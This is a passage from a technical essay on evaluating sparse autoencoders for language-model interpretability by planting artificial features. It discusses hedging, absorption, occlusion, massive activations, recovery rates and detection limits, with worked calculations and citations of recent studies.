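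One close neighbour causes limited interference if both features have latents. The encoder can read the activation along a direction perpendicular to the neighbour's direction $u$, so the neighbour doesn't trigger the planted feature's latent. At a cosine of $\rho$ this preserves a share $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the planted signal, or 80% at 0.6. The larger risk is that the planted feature never gets a latent. The neighbour's latent can already reproduce part of the planted direction $v$, so without a sparsity penalty a separate latent reduces squared reconstruction error by at most $(1-\rho^2)\,a^2$ per firing, instead of $a^2$. At a cosine of 0.6 the reduction is 36% smaller, which is enough to move a feature from just above the cut-off for getting a latent to below it.

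### A neighbour without a latent

Temporal overlap can spoil the learned direction even when the firing is perfect. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the planted feature does, always with the same strength. A second feature has direction $u$, perpendicular to $v$, and magnitude $b$, and no other latent represents it. The decoder direction that minimises the squared error is then proportional to the difference between the average activation when the latent is on and the average when it is off. That difference is

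$$a\,v + c\,b\,u,$$

where $c$ is the probability that the second feature is present when the planted feature is on, minus the probability that it is present when the planted feature is off. The cosine between the learned direction and $v$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,b/a)^2}}.$$

If the second feature is equally strong, and is present at half of the planted firings but almost nowhere else, $c$ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.89. The latent has an F1 score of 1 and still narrowly fails a criterion of 0.9. It would pass at 0.8. Other cases look like this:

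| Excess co-firing $c$ | Neighbour half as strong | Equally strong | Twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

If the latent can also fire more strongly when the second feature is present, the best direction tilts further, and 0.89 becomes 0.85.

Because $c$ measures only the excess, it would be zero if the second feature were present at half of all positions, regardless of whether the planted one was present. The decoder's constant vector would then include the second feature's average contribution, and the latent would point along $v$. In the basic GPT-2 design, a coin toss decides when each planted feature fires, so $c$ is zero, apart from chance variation, for every natural feature. The design therefore measures recovery without temporal interference, which probably makes its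 results too optimistic for features that co-occur with others.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this kind of mixing hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained SAEs with a single latent on simulated data containing two perpendicular features of equal strength, so one feature always lacked a latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly, and the constant vector contained the other with a weight of 0.2, equal to its firing rate. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, in 20% of the first feature's firings, the latent also included a component of the second feature about a quarter as large as that of the first. The calculation with variable strength predicts 0.24. With a component of that size, the latent still has a cosine of 0.97 with the first feature, so mild hedging would pass most recovery criteria.

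When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated but not nested. In that case, mixing in the second feature makes the latent fire more often, which the penalty discourages. SAEs with two latents learned the correlated features correctly.

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in language model SAEs. They added 64 latents to SAEs trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and continued training. They also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. They measured how far the new latents had shifted the existing decoder directions, counting only the shift within the space that the new latents span and subtracting the value for 64 random directions. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer,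 but some remained at 65,536. This is good evidence that existing latents contain parts of missing features. The experiment doesn't measure how far any one latent is from the correct direction, as a test with a planted feature would.

### Absorption

A wider SAE can produce a different error when one feature always implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) simulated four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping feature 1's firing rate the same. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 now added both features to the reconstruction.

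The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to merge two features that are active together. If both features have magnitude 1, two separate latents reconstruct their sum perfectly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent that points halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, does the same with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, so the loss favours it even though it matches neither feature. In a TopK SAE, the combined latent frees one of the $k$ places.

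The outcome of an injection test depends on whether the planted feature is the parent or the child. If the child is planted and its parent is equally strong, the child's latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the planted direction, and the test counts the child as missed. A planted parent gets a latent with the right direction, but the latent sometimes fails to fire when the parent is present, which shows up only in the recall score.

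Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, deleting the latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

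They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases in which the main latent is inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the measure to include partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones, so changing the width to reduce one error increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more, because their inner groups of latents are in effect narrow SAEs.

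Some evidence from real activations suggests that breaking up co-occurrence helps. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the input tokens with "..." while collecting training activations for Matryoshka SAEs. With 20 latents active per token, a score that is higher when there is less absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160m and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, the score for Gemma fell slightly. Masking also changes the activations of the surrounding tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of when features fire. Planted features would isolate it, because the tester can change when they fire without changing anything else.

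### Occlusion in the indirect-object task

The best evidence that one real feature can hide another comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). They had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where John is the subject and the correct answer is the indirect object, Mary.

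At the last word, one of the model's attention heads computes a 64-number vector, called a query, that helps determine which earlier words it reads from. The query contains information about both names, and removing either name's contribution changes the model's output by a similar amount. The researchers estimated a direction for each name in each role by averaging the queries for all sentences with that name in that role, then subtracting the overall average. The indirect-object directions were slightly longer.

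Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs with a wide range of widths and penalties on these vectors, and counted a name as found if some latent detected it with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The SAEs found up to 85% of the indirect objects but never more than 10% of the subjects, a pattern the researchers call occlusion.

A shortage of latents can't explain the effect. The largest SAEs had 8,192 latents for 216 names in two roles, and the SAEs tended to use ten or more latents for a single yes-or-no property, the order of the two names. The L1 gain formula explains part of the effect, because the penalty exaggerates differences in magnitude. With $\lambda/2 = 1$, a feature of magnitude 3 has a gain of $4p$ and one of magnitude 2.5 has a gain of $2.25p$. But the weaker feature's gain is still positive, so an SAE with spare latents should eventually learn one for it.

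To test whether magnitude was responsible, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object direction from each vector and retrained the SAE. As the fraction grew, the SAE found more subjects and fewer indirect objects. This is close to an injection test in reverse, on real activations, and it shows that the strength of one set of features affects the recovery of another. A simulation with random directions and the same two average lengths produced a milder effect, in which the SAEs found the longer features more easily at an F1 threshold of 0.9 but not at lower thresholds. Magnitude is evidently one cause, but probably not the only one, since the real subjects were hard to find even at a threshold of 0.5.

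The sentences all follow templates, so every vector contains exactly one name in each role. Features rarely occur together so consistently in ordinary text. A tester could create the same situation with planted features by adding one member of a strong group and one member of a weaker group at each chosen position, then varying the ratio of their magnitudes. Even then, the result might not carry over to natural features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) note that injected features, much like toy models, may miss something crucial about real networks.

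### When the latents match nothing

Most latents in the 200 simulated SAEs that Plascencia trained did not lie close to one or two features, whereas hedging, absorption and merging are all described in terms of latents that do. Plascencia designed the experiment to find out when an SAE stops recovering nested features and starts merging them. It divided 256 features into pairs and varied the share of nested pairs from none to all. In a nested pair, the second feature could fire only with the first.

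Theory predicts merging. In a research agenda on superposition, Levine proves that the best possible sparse dictionary for a single nested pair of features has one direction for the parent and another for the sum of parent and child, which is the absorption solution. Plascencia counted a latent as merged if it was within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features, with both weights at least 0.1, and had a cosine of at most 0.9 with each feature.

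None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent, but none recovered all the features either, and the median best cosines were only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. A faster training method made it possible to run all the planned settings, with 3,300 more SAEs, and again none contained a merged latent or recovered all the features.

Nesting made little difference. At the strongest penalty, the median best cosine was 0.58 with no nested pairs and 0.47 when every pair was nested. This decline may not be due to nesting, because nested children also fired less often than other features (once in 1,024 inputs, compared with once in 32). Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 had a larger effect, raising the median from 0.57 to 0.71 in one setting.

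The result doesn't refute the theory, which describes the best dictionary for two features when the latent activations are also chosen optimally. Plascencia's SAEs had many features and a simple encoder, and they may not have reached the minimum of their loss. The result also differs from the four-feature simulation, where SAEs recovered independent features. The crowding mentioned earlier is a plausible reason for this difference. If $k$ equally strong features with random directions are active in $d$ dimensions, their combined contribution along any other feature's direction is typically $\sqrt{k/d}$ of one feature's strength. This ratio is 0.35 for Plascencia's eight features in 64 dimensions, while the contribution is zero for the simulation's four perpendicular features. The ratio would be 0.29 for 64 features in 768 dimensions, so crowding on this scale could well occur in a language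 model.

A best cosine of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a planted feature has merged with a particular neighbour. The tester can check by removing the component along $v$ from the closest latent's direction and comparing the remainder with the latents of SAEs trained without planting. One of those latents should match most of the remainder if the feature has merged with a neighbour, but none will if the solution is diffuse.

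### Very large activations

A few enormous activations can interfere with everything else. As described earlier, they put most of the variance in many middle layers along a single direction. One latent could represent this direction, but Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs usually build it from dozens of partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. Without a penalty on the size of latent activations, many such combinations are equally good, and each random seed produces a different one.

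Massive activations can interfere with the recovery of planted features of ordinary magnitude because the SAE limits how many latents can be active on each token. On tokens with a massive activation, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. That leaves roughly one latent for everything else, so the SAE will usually miss a vector planted at such a token. These tokens are rare, so the SAE would miss few firings of a feature planted at random positions. But massive activations often occur at the start of a text, and the SAE could miss nearly all the firings of a feature planted mainly there.

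The damage also extends to other tokens. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the rest of the activation fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% for the other models they tested. About 84% of GPT-2's improvement came from ordinary tokens. They suggest that removing the direction left the SAE more capacity for other features. Planted features should therefore benefit little in GPT-2 but could benefit a lot in Qwen, although nobody has measured this.

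Overall reconstruction scores would not reveal the problem. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, the 80 planted features of the earlier design add about 0.6% to the variance outside the dominant direction, or only about 0.02% of the total variance, so an SAE could miss all of them with almost no change in its score.

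Dropping the first token of each text is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The tester should check this share after any filtering and before planting.

### How planted features affect the others

Planted features can also change how well a decomposition recovers the background's own features. Counting how many natural latents survive planting is a crude way to detect this, because variation between random seeds hides small effects and a latent can shift noticeably and still count as matched. Suppose a natural feature fires at 1% of positions and the tester plants an equally strong, perpendicular feature at a tenth of those positions. If the planted feature has no latent of its own, the natural feature's latent tilts towards it, but its cosine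 with its old direction is still 0.995.

A more sensitive test adapts the procedure that Chanin and colleagues used for hedging. The tester starts with one trained SAE and continues training two copies of it on the same tokens in the same order, one with the planted feature and one without. For each existing latent $i$, the tester then computes

$$\big(d_i^{\text{planted}} - d_i^{\text{control}}\big)\cdot v,$$

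and repeats the calculation with random directions that were not planted. In the example, the value for the natural feature's latent should be about 0.1. The noise should be much lower than in a comparison of two SAEs trained from scratch, because small disturbances late in training change few latents, as Yeung found. The drawback is that an SAE that has already assigned its latents may be slower to give one to a new feature, so the tester shouldn't use these runs to estimate a recovery rate.

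The choice of natural latents to follow also matters, because those with the largest effect on the language model's output may not recur across runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, according to Delisle and Tan. Most of them were pieces of the dominant direction. The tester should remove that direction first and then follow latents that appear in nearly every control run.

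All of these tests use latents as stand-ins for natural features. The tester can measure interference more cleanly by injecting two groups of features. Group A has the same directions, positions and magnitudes in every run, and group B is present in only half of the runs. Any systematic change in the recovery of A must then come from B. The tester can separately vary the number of features in B and their strength, direction and timing.

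Using the same A features in both conditions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose there are 100 A features, and adding B causes the SAE to miss 15 that it found before and find 5 that it missed before. The recovery rate falls by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 14 if each condition used different features. The tester still needs several seeds for each condition.

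## What a recovery rate says about the network's own features

An injection test measures how often a decomposition finds artificial features, but researchers usually want to know how often it finds the network's own. The argument that connects the two runs as follows:

- Under given conditions, such as a firing rate of 0.001 and a magnitude of $4s$, the decomposition recovers a share $R$ of planted features.
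- Natural features under the same conditions are about as easy to find as planted ones.
- Therefore, the decomposition recovers about $R$ of the natural features under those conditions.

The tester measures $R$ directly, with a known margin of error. The claim that natural features are as easy to find as injected ones is an assumption, and no experiment appears to have tested it on a language model.

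Even if the assumption holds, the conclusion applies to only one set of conditions at a time. As with planets, the overall recovery rate depends on what share of features are easy to find, which nobody knows for natural features.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. A planted feature usually has one exact direction and fires at positions chosen independently of the text. If this makes it easier to find than a natural feature with the same firing rate and magnitude, $R$ is an upper limit on the recovery rate for natural features. A low $R$ then means that the decomposition misses many of them, but a high $R$ is much weaker evidence that it finds them. $R$ may not be an upper limit if the pipeline starts every latent in the directions where activations vary most, because it could find natural features there and miss planted ones in other directions.

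### Features that are not single directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that many researchers now think of a feature as a low-dimensional subspace of activation space. For example, a network might represent the day of the week as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A recovery rate for single directions gives no information about whether a decomposition would find the circle.

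The tester can respond by planting circles as well. With two perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and an angle $\varphi_t$ that varies between firings, the planted vector is

$$a\,z_t\,(v_1\cos\varphi_t + v_2\sin\varphi_t).$$

Cosine similarity with the best single latent is the wrong score for a feature whose values lie on a circle. Three latents spaced 120° apart in the circle's plane could reconstruct every point on the circle with at most two active at once, yet the best cosine similarity would be only 0.5 for points midway between two latents. The tester should therefore check whether a small group of latents spans the plane and fires at the right positions.

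Planting circles only partly answers the objection, because the network may use shapes that nobody has thought to plant. But the objection only narrows the conclusion. The recovery rate is still relevant to features that are single directions, and anyone who reads an SAE's latents as features already assumes that many features are.

### Directions that the network does not use

The network computes its natural features and uses them in later layers, but it does neither with a planted direction. This difference matters less when an SAE is trained on stored activations, because that training doesn't involve the later layers. The network's use of a feature can then affect recovery only through statistics such as when the feature fires, how strongly, and with which other features. The tester can imitate some of these.

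The objection is stronger against the claim that a decomposition finds the important features. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, transplanted parts of a subspace associated with moral content from one prompt's activations to another's. Transplanting only the direction with the most variance produced 1% of the full activation's effect on refusals and 5% of its effect on the model's moral judgments. Transplanting 16 directions produced 27% and 66%. These are rough estimates from 23 pairs of prompts, but they show that a direction can have high variance but little influence on the model's behavior. A decomposition that recovers nearly all strong planted features may therefore miss weak natural ones that strongly affect the network's behavior.

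Finding a latent also doesn't establish what it does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with TopK SAEs trained on real activations from two small Pythia models. A latent passed a descriptive test if some next token was more than four times as common where the latent fired as in the text overall. All 16 deliberately meaningless candidates failed this test. The researchers then took the latents that passed most clearly and deleted each one's contribution from the activations. This harmed predictions of the associated token significantly more than other predictions for 45% of them, versus 0.5% for comparable latents associated with other tokens.

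The remaining 55% could lack the supposed effect, or the deletion test could have missed it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers applied it to directions that they had computed specifically to influence the token's probability. In Pythia-160M, it detected 90% of these directions, compared with 40% of the latents. Dividing 40% by 90%, as astronomers divide by completeness, suggests that about 44% of the latents have the supposed effect. This correction assumes that the test is equally sensitive to the computed directions and the latents, just as a recovery rate assumes that planted features resemble the network's own. The test is probably less sensitive to ordinary latents, which weren't computed to have this influence, so the true share may be higher. In Pythia-410M, deleting the computed directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

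### Conditions known only for features already found

To apply a recovery rate, the tester has to know the firing rates and magnitudes of natural features. The obvious source is a list of latents from an existing SAE, but that list overrepresents whatever the SAE finds easily. If $q_c$ is the share of found features under condition $c$, and $R_c$ is the recovery rate there, the overall recovery rate is

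$$\left(\sum_c \frac{q_c}{R_c}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose 80% of the found features come from conditions with a recovery rate of 90%, and 20% from conditions with a rate of 10%. Averaging these rates over the found features gives 74%, but the formula gives 35%, because each feature found at the 10% rate represents ten that exist. As with planets, the formula cannot account for features under conditions where the recovery rate is zero.

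The latents' statistics can also differ from those of the features they represent. An L1 penalty makes a latent's activations too small, absorption makes it fire too rarely, and splitting divides a feature's firings among several latents. A tester who copies an absorbed latent's firing rate will plant a feature that is rarer than the natural one.

One reply is to report the recovery rate for each condition instead of an overall figure. A statement such as "If a feature fires on one token in a thousand at a magnitude of $4s$, this SAE has a 60% chance of finding it" is useful even if nobody knows how many such features exist, though it still depends on the resemblance assumption. The other reply is to measure firing rates and magnitudes without an SAE, which researchers can do when they can label the feature in the text.

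### What a failed search means

Suppose a researcher looks for a latent that represents deception and finds none. If $\pi$ is the probability, before the search, that the network has such a feature, and the search would find it with probability $R$, then the probability afterwards is

$$\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + 1 - \pi}.$$

This assumes that the search never reports a feature that isn't there.

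| Chance of finding the feature if it exists | Initially 10% likely to exist | Initially 50% | Initially 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |

Without a measured value of $R$, the researcher doesn't know which row applies, and in the bottom row the failed search provides hardly any evidence.

An injection test can give a detection limit, such as the smallest magnitude at which the recovery rate reaches 95% for a given firing rate. Showing a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence requires recovering all of 59 independent planted features. The GPT-2 design plants 100 features at each combination of firing rate and magnitude, so it could show this only for combinations with at most one miss, and it would need more features to allow for the fact that those sharing an SAE may not be independent. The limit also has to account for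 every step of the search, including the researcher's recognition of the latent. If an SAE learns a latent for 80% of such features and the researcher recognises 70% of those latents from their examples, the search finds 56% of the features.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a model's refusal direction lies in a subspace of moral concepts, but a low score could not have shown that it lies outside. The positive control measured the extent to which known moral directions lay in the subspace that moral directions span. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance was 0.557. The score therefore did not distinguish directions that belonged in the subspace from random ones.

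The cause was a shortage of effective dimensions at that token. Reblitz-Richardson measured these with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. It was 14.7 before the reply and at least 40 within the text of the request, where the positive control worked. An average over all tokens would have hidden the problem. Someone who wants to interpret the absence of a latent for a feature that occurs at one kind of token should therefore plant features at that kind of token.

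Comparison with random directions can also mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance within the request, so random directions matched to the covariance scored as high as 0.92 and almost no real direction stood out from them. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance or removing the largest dimensions usually helped. But on one measurement, the refusal direction scored above its controls after rescaling and below them after removal. A tester who plants covariance-matched directions should therefore try both methods and distrust any result that changes between them.

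Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating whether an experiment could detect the effect before running it. In one case, the model already refused nearly every request in the test, so no feasible number of extra prompts would have made the effect detectable. The GPT-2 design has a similar problem for features with 50 firings at a magnitude of $1s$, because training more SAEs would only measure a recovery rate of zero more precisely.

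*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows why researchers should measure detection limits on real data. Braun wanted to tell from a model's activations whether it had seen a benchmark's questions during training. On simulated activations with a planted effect, the method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two percentage points in a classifier's accuracy. On real models, the method's correction for superficial differences between texts was unreliable. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, so the combined uncertainty was about 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test had assumed. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

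The problem did not appear in the simulation because the correction there used the quantity that caused the superficial differences, while on real text only a rough substitute was available. Braun also found no effect in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Braun had no detection limit for real models, and so leaves open whether these models carry such a signal. A detection limit for SAEs measured on simulated activations could be wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to plant features in real activations.

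### Random baselines and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with constrained ones on real activations, and the usual scores separated the extreme cases. An SAE with a fully frozen random decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained one. A soft-frozen SAE, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, was harder to distinguish. It matched or beat trained SAEs at changing one fact in the model's output without affecting others. Even the fully frozen decoder could match a trained SAE at detecting a concept with a single latent, because some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

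An injection test should separate all of these from an SAE that learns the right directions. By the chance formula given earlier, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with a random planted direction. The fully frozen decoder would therefore find nothing. A soft-frozen latent that starts at 0.10 can rotate towards the planted direction until its cosine similarity is

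$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.10^2} \approx 0.68.$$

This baseline cannot reach 0.8, however long it trains, but it could pass at a threshold of 0.6. The tester should therefore choose the threshold with such baselines in mind. In another baseline, Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, which leaves the decoder free to learn the planted direction. That SAE should fail on firing, because no random encoder vector responds much more strongly to the planted direction than to the background.

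We don't yet know whether ordinary SAEs would do better. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay close to their starting values even without a constraint, and suggest that training mainly makes small adjustments to them. If so, ordinary SAEs should miss random planted directions, even strong and common ones. Recovering those directions would show that the explanation is wrong, at least for strong and common features. An injection test could settle this without requiring us to know any of the network's natural features.

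Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. The two sets of SAEs often had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires. The description scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding, its initial vector, with fresh noise at every occurrence. Text has a sparse structure of its own, which a random network may simply preserve. In trained networks, the latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they mostly kept responding to one or a few.

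An injection test might not distinguish a trained network from a random one, because a planted direction can be as easy to find in either. A high recovery rate therefore would not show that the network had learned anything. The random network is still useful for comparison. If an SAE finds 80% of planted features in the random network and 50% in the trained one, the difference suggests that learned features interfere with recovery, provided the tester has scaled the planted features to match each network's activations.

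### Supervised dictionaries as a bridge

Researchers can find some natural features without an SAE. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) do this for tasks whose relevant attributes they know, such as which of two names is the subject of a sentence. They first estimate which attention heads carry each attribute, from how much the model's answer would change if a head's output came from a prompt with a different value of that attribute. They then use labelled prompts to compute one vector for each value of each attribute, and these vectors form a supervised dictionary.

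On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, the supervised dictionary could replace the original activations with little loss, and edits made with it changed the model's answer as intended in more than 90% of attempts. With public SAEs, even editing 16 latents often failed to change the subject or the order of the names. On a simpler pattern-copying task in Gemma-2-2B, two edits succeeded in 25% of cases with an SAE of about 65,000 latents and in about 5% with one of about 16,000.

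The features in a supervised dictionary are real ones that the network uses, unlike planted features. But researchers have to choose the tasks and attributes in advance, and the prompts follow rigid templates. A supervised dictionary can show that an SAE misses a particular feature, while an injection test can show how misses depend on firing rate and magnitude.

Comparing planted features with supervised ones would test the resemblance assumption directly. The tester measures the firing rate and magnitude of each supervised feature, then plants artificial features with the same values in the same activations. The tester applies the same SAE and matching rule to both groups. If the SAE finds 60% of the planted features but only 20% of the supervised ones, the resemblance assumption fails for this task, and the planted recovery rate is three times too high. If the two rates agree, the assumption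 becomes more credible for features of this kind. If a gap remains, the tester can also copy the supervised features' co-occurrence and overlap to see which closes it.

Averages over labelled prompts are imperfect directions because they can include anything that tends to accompany the attribute. The comparison would also cover only features that people thought to label, which may be unusually easy to find. It would still be stronger evidence than tests with any number of additional random directions.

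### Whether benchmark scores track recovery

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* similarly evaluates the scores that researchers already use. On simulated data, sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can detect a concept, was the best of them. Its ranking of 35 trained SAEs mostly agreed with a ranking by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. But it reached its ceiling too early. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

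A score for removing spurious correlations did much worse. It checks whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without damaging another, and a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, this score and a related one fell as training progressed when the researchers tested the effect of deleting 500 latents. In a comparison of four similar SAE designs, with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

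Researchers could not check two common scores this way on simulated activations, which come with no text to describe and no language model to edit. An injection test on real activations has both. A tester could train a range of SAEs on the same planted data and see whether those with better verbal descriptions also recover more planted features. A strong correlation would support the description score as a measure of quality, and a weak one would give researchers reason to stop using it to choose between SAEs. This test would validate the scores only for features that resemble the planted ones.

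### Why natural features are hard to count

Astronomers estimate how many planets exist by dividing the number they find by completeness. The same calculation would fail for features even if completeness were known exactly, because there is no agreed rule for counting features as there is for planets. A wider SAE may replace a latent for dogs with separate latents for twenty breeds, which could be counted as one feature or twenty.

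Suppose 3,000 of an SAE's 4,096 latents are convincing, and tests with planted features suggest a completeness of 30%. Dividing 3,000 by 0.3 gives a corrected count of 10,000. If a wider SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 40,000 are convincing, and a completeness of 50%, the corrected count is 80,000. The Kepler team checked its correction by making the acceptance rule stricter and confirming that the corrected count barely changed. In this example, the corrected count is eight times higher for the wider SAE because the units being counted are smaller.

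Testers can't easily use planted features to correct for splitting. A planted direction with random timing has no subtypes, so an SAE is unlikely to split it. A tester could plant one parent feature with twenty children, but the tester would then have chosen the number of features, so the result would not show how the network divides its own concepts.

The count also requires a measure of false alarms. Astronomers get one by inverting or scrambling their data, which removes the signals of real planets and keeps the noise. No known transformation removes a network's features and keeps everything else. A network with random weights is perhaps the closest substitute, but many of the latents found in its activations have convincing descriptions too. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents a feature the network learned.

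Researchers can count features if they fix the list in advance. Makelov and colleagues could measure what share of 216 names an SAE found in each role because the names defined the units. A corrected estimate would also make sense for a class such as "features for individual countries", if researchers specify what counts as such a feature. There may be no single correct total for all the features in a language model.

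### If neurons are the natural features

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata disputes an assumption behind much of the case for testing SAEs, that a network's features point in directions that its individual neurons don't reveal. Cammarata estimates from an audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata says another 7% or so have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained. According to Cammarata, neurons' behavior looked confused mainly because neurons extend their original job to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

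The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, up from 1.7% of all its neurons in 2023. Sampling error on the new figure is only about four percentage points, and the larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda considers Cammarata's definition too loose, and Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. In a compatible result, Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This fits the earlier finding of Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

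If these claims are right, choosing realistic directions to plant becomes much easier. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. The vector's direction can be read from the model's weights, and the neuron's activity on every token is easy to record. Researchers would have many natural directions whose magnitudes and firing rates don't depend on any SAE. They could plant artificial features with the same statistics and compare their recovery with that of the natural ones, as with supervised dictionaries but for thousands of features at once. Because a neuron's positive and negative activity can have different meanings, some planted features should come in pairs with opposite directions.

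One complication is that many neurons are never exactly silent, so their firing rates depend on the chosen cut-off. The residual stream also contains the outputs of attention heads, and an important feature may be a combination of neurons rather than a single one. Nanda's doubt that single neurons give a complete picture applies here too.

The choice of direction matters even more for activations recorded inside an MLP block, where each neuron has its own axis. In GPT-2 small this space has 3,072 dimensions, and a random planted direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the closest neuron. If each neuron is one feature, the list of neurons is a perfect decomposition of the natural features without any training, but it would recover none of the planted ones. Planting a new feature on a single neuron wouldn't fix this, because that neuron would then represent two unrelated features,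 which Cammarata and Anthropic say seldom happens.
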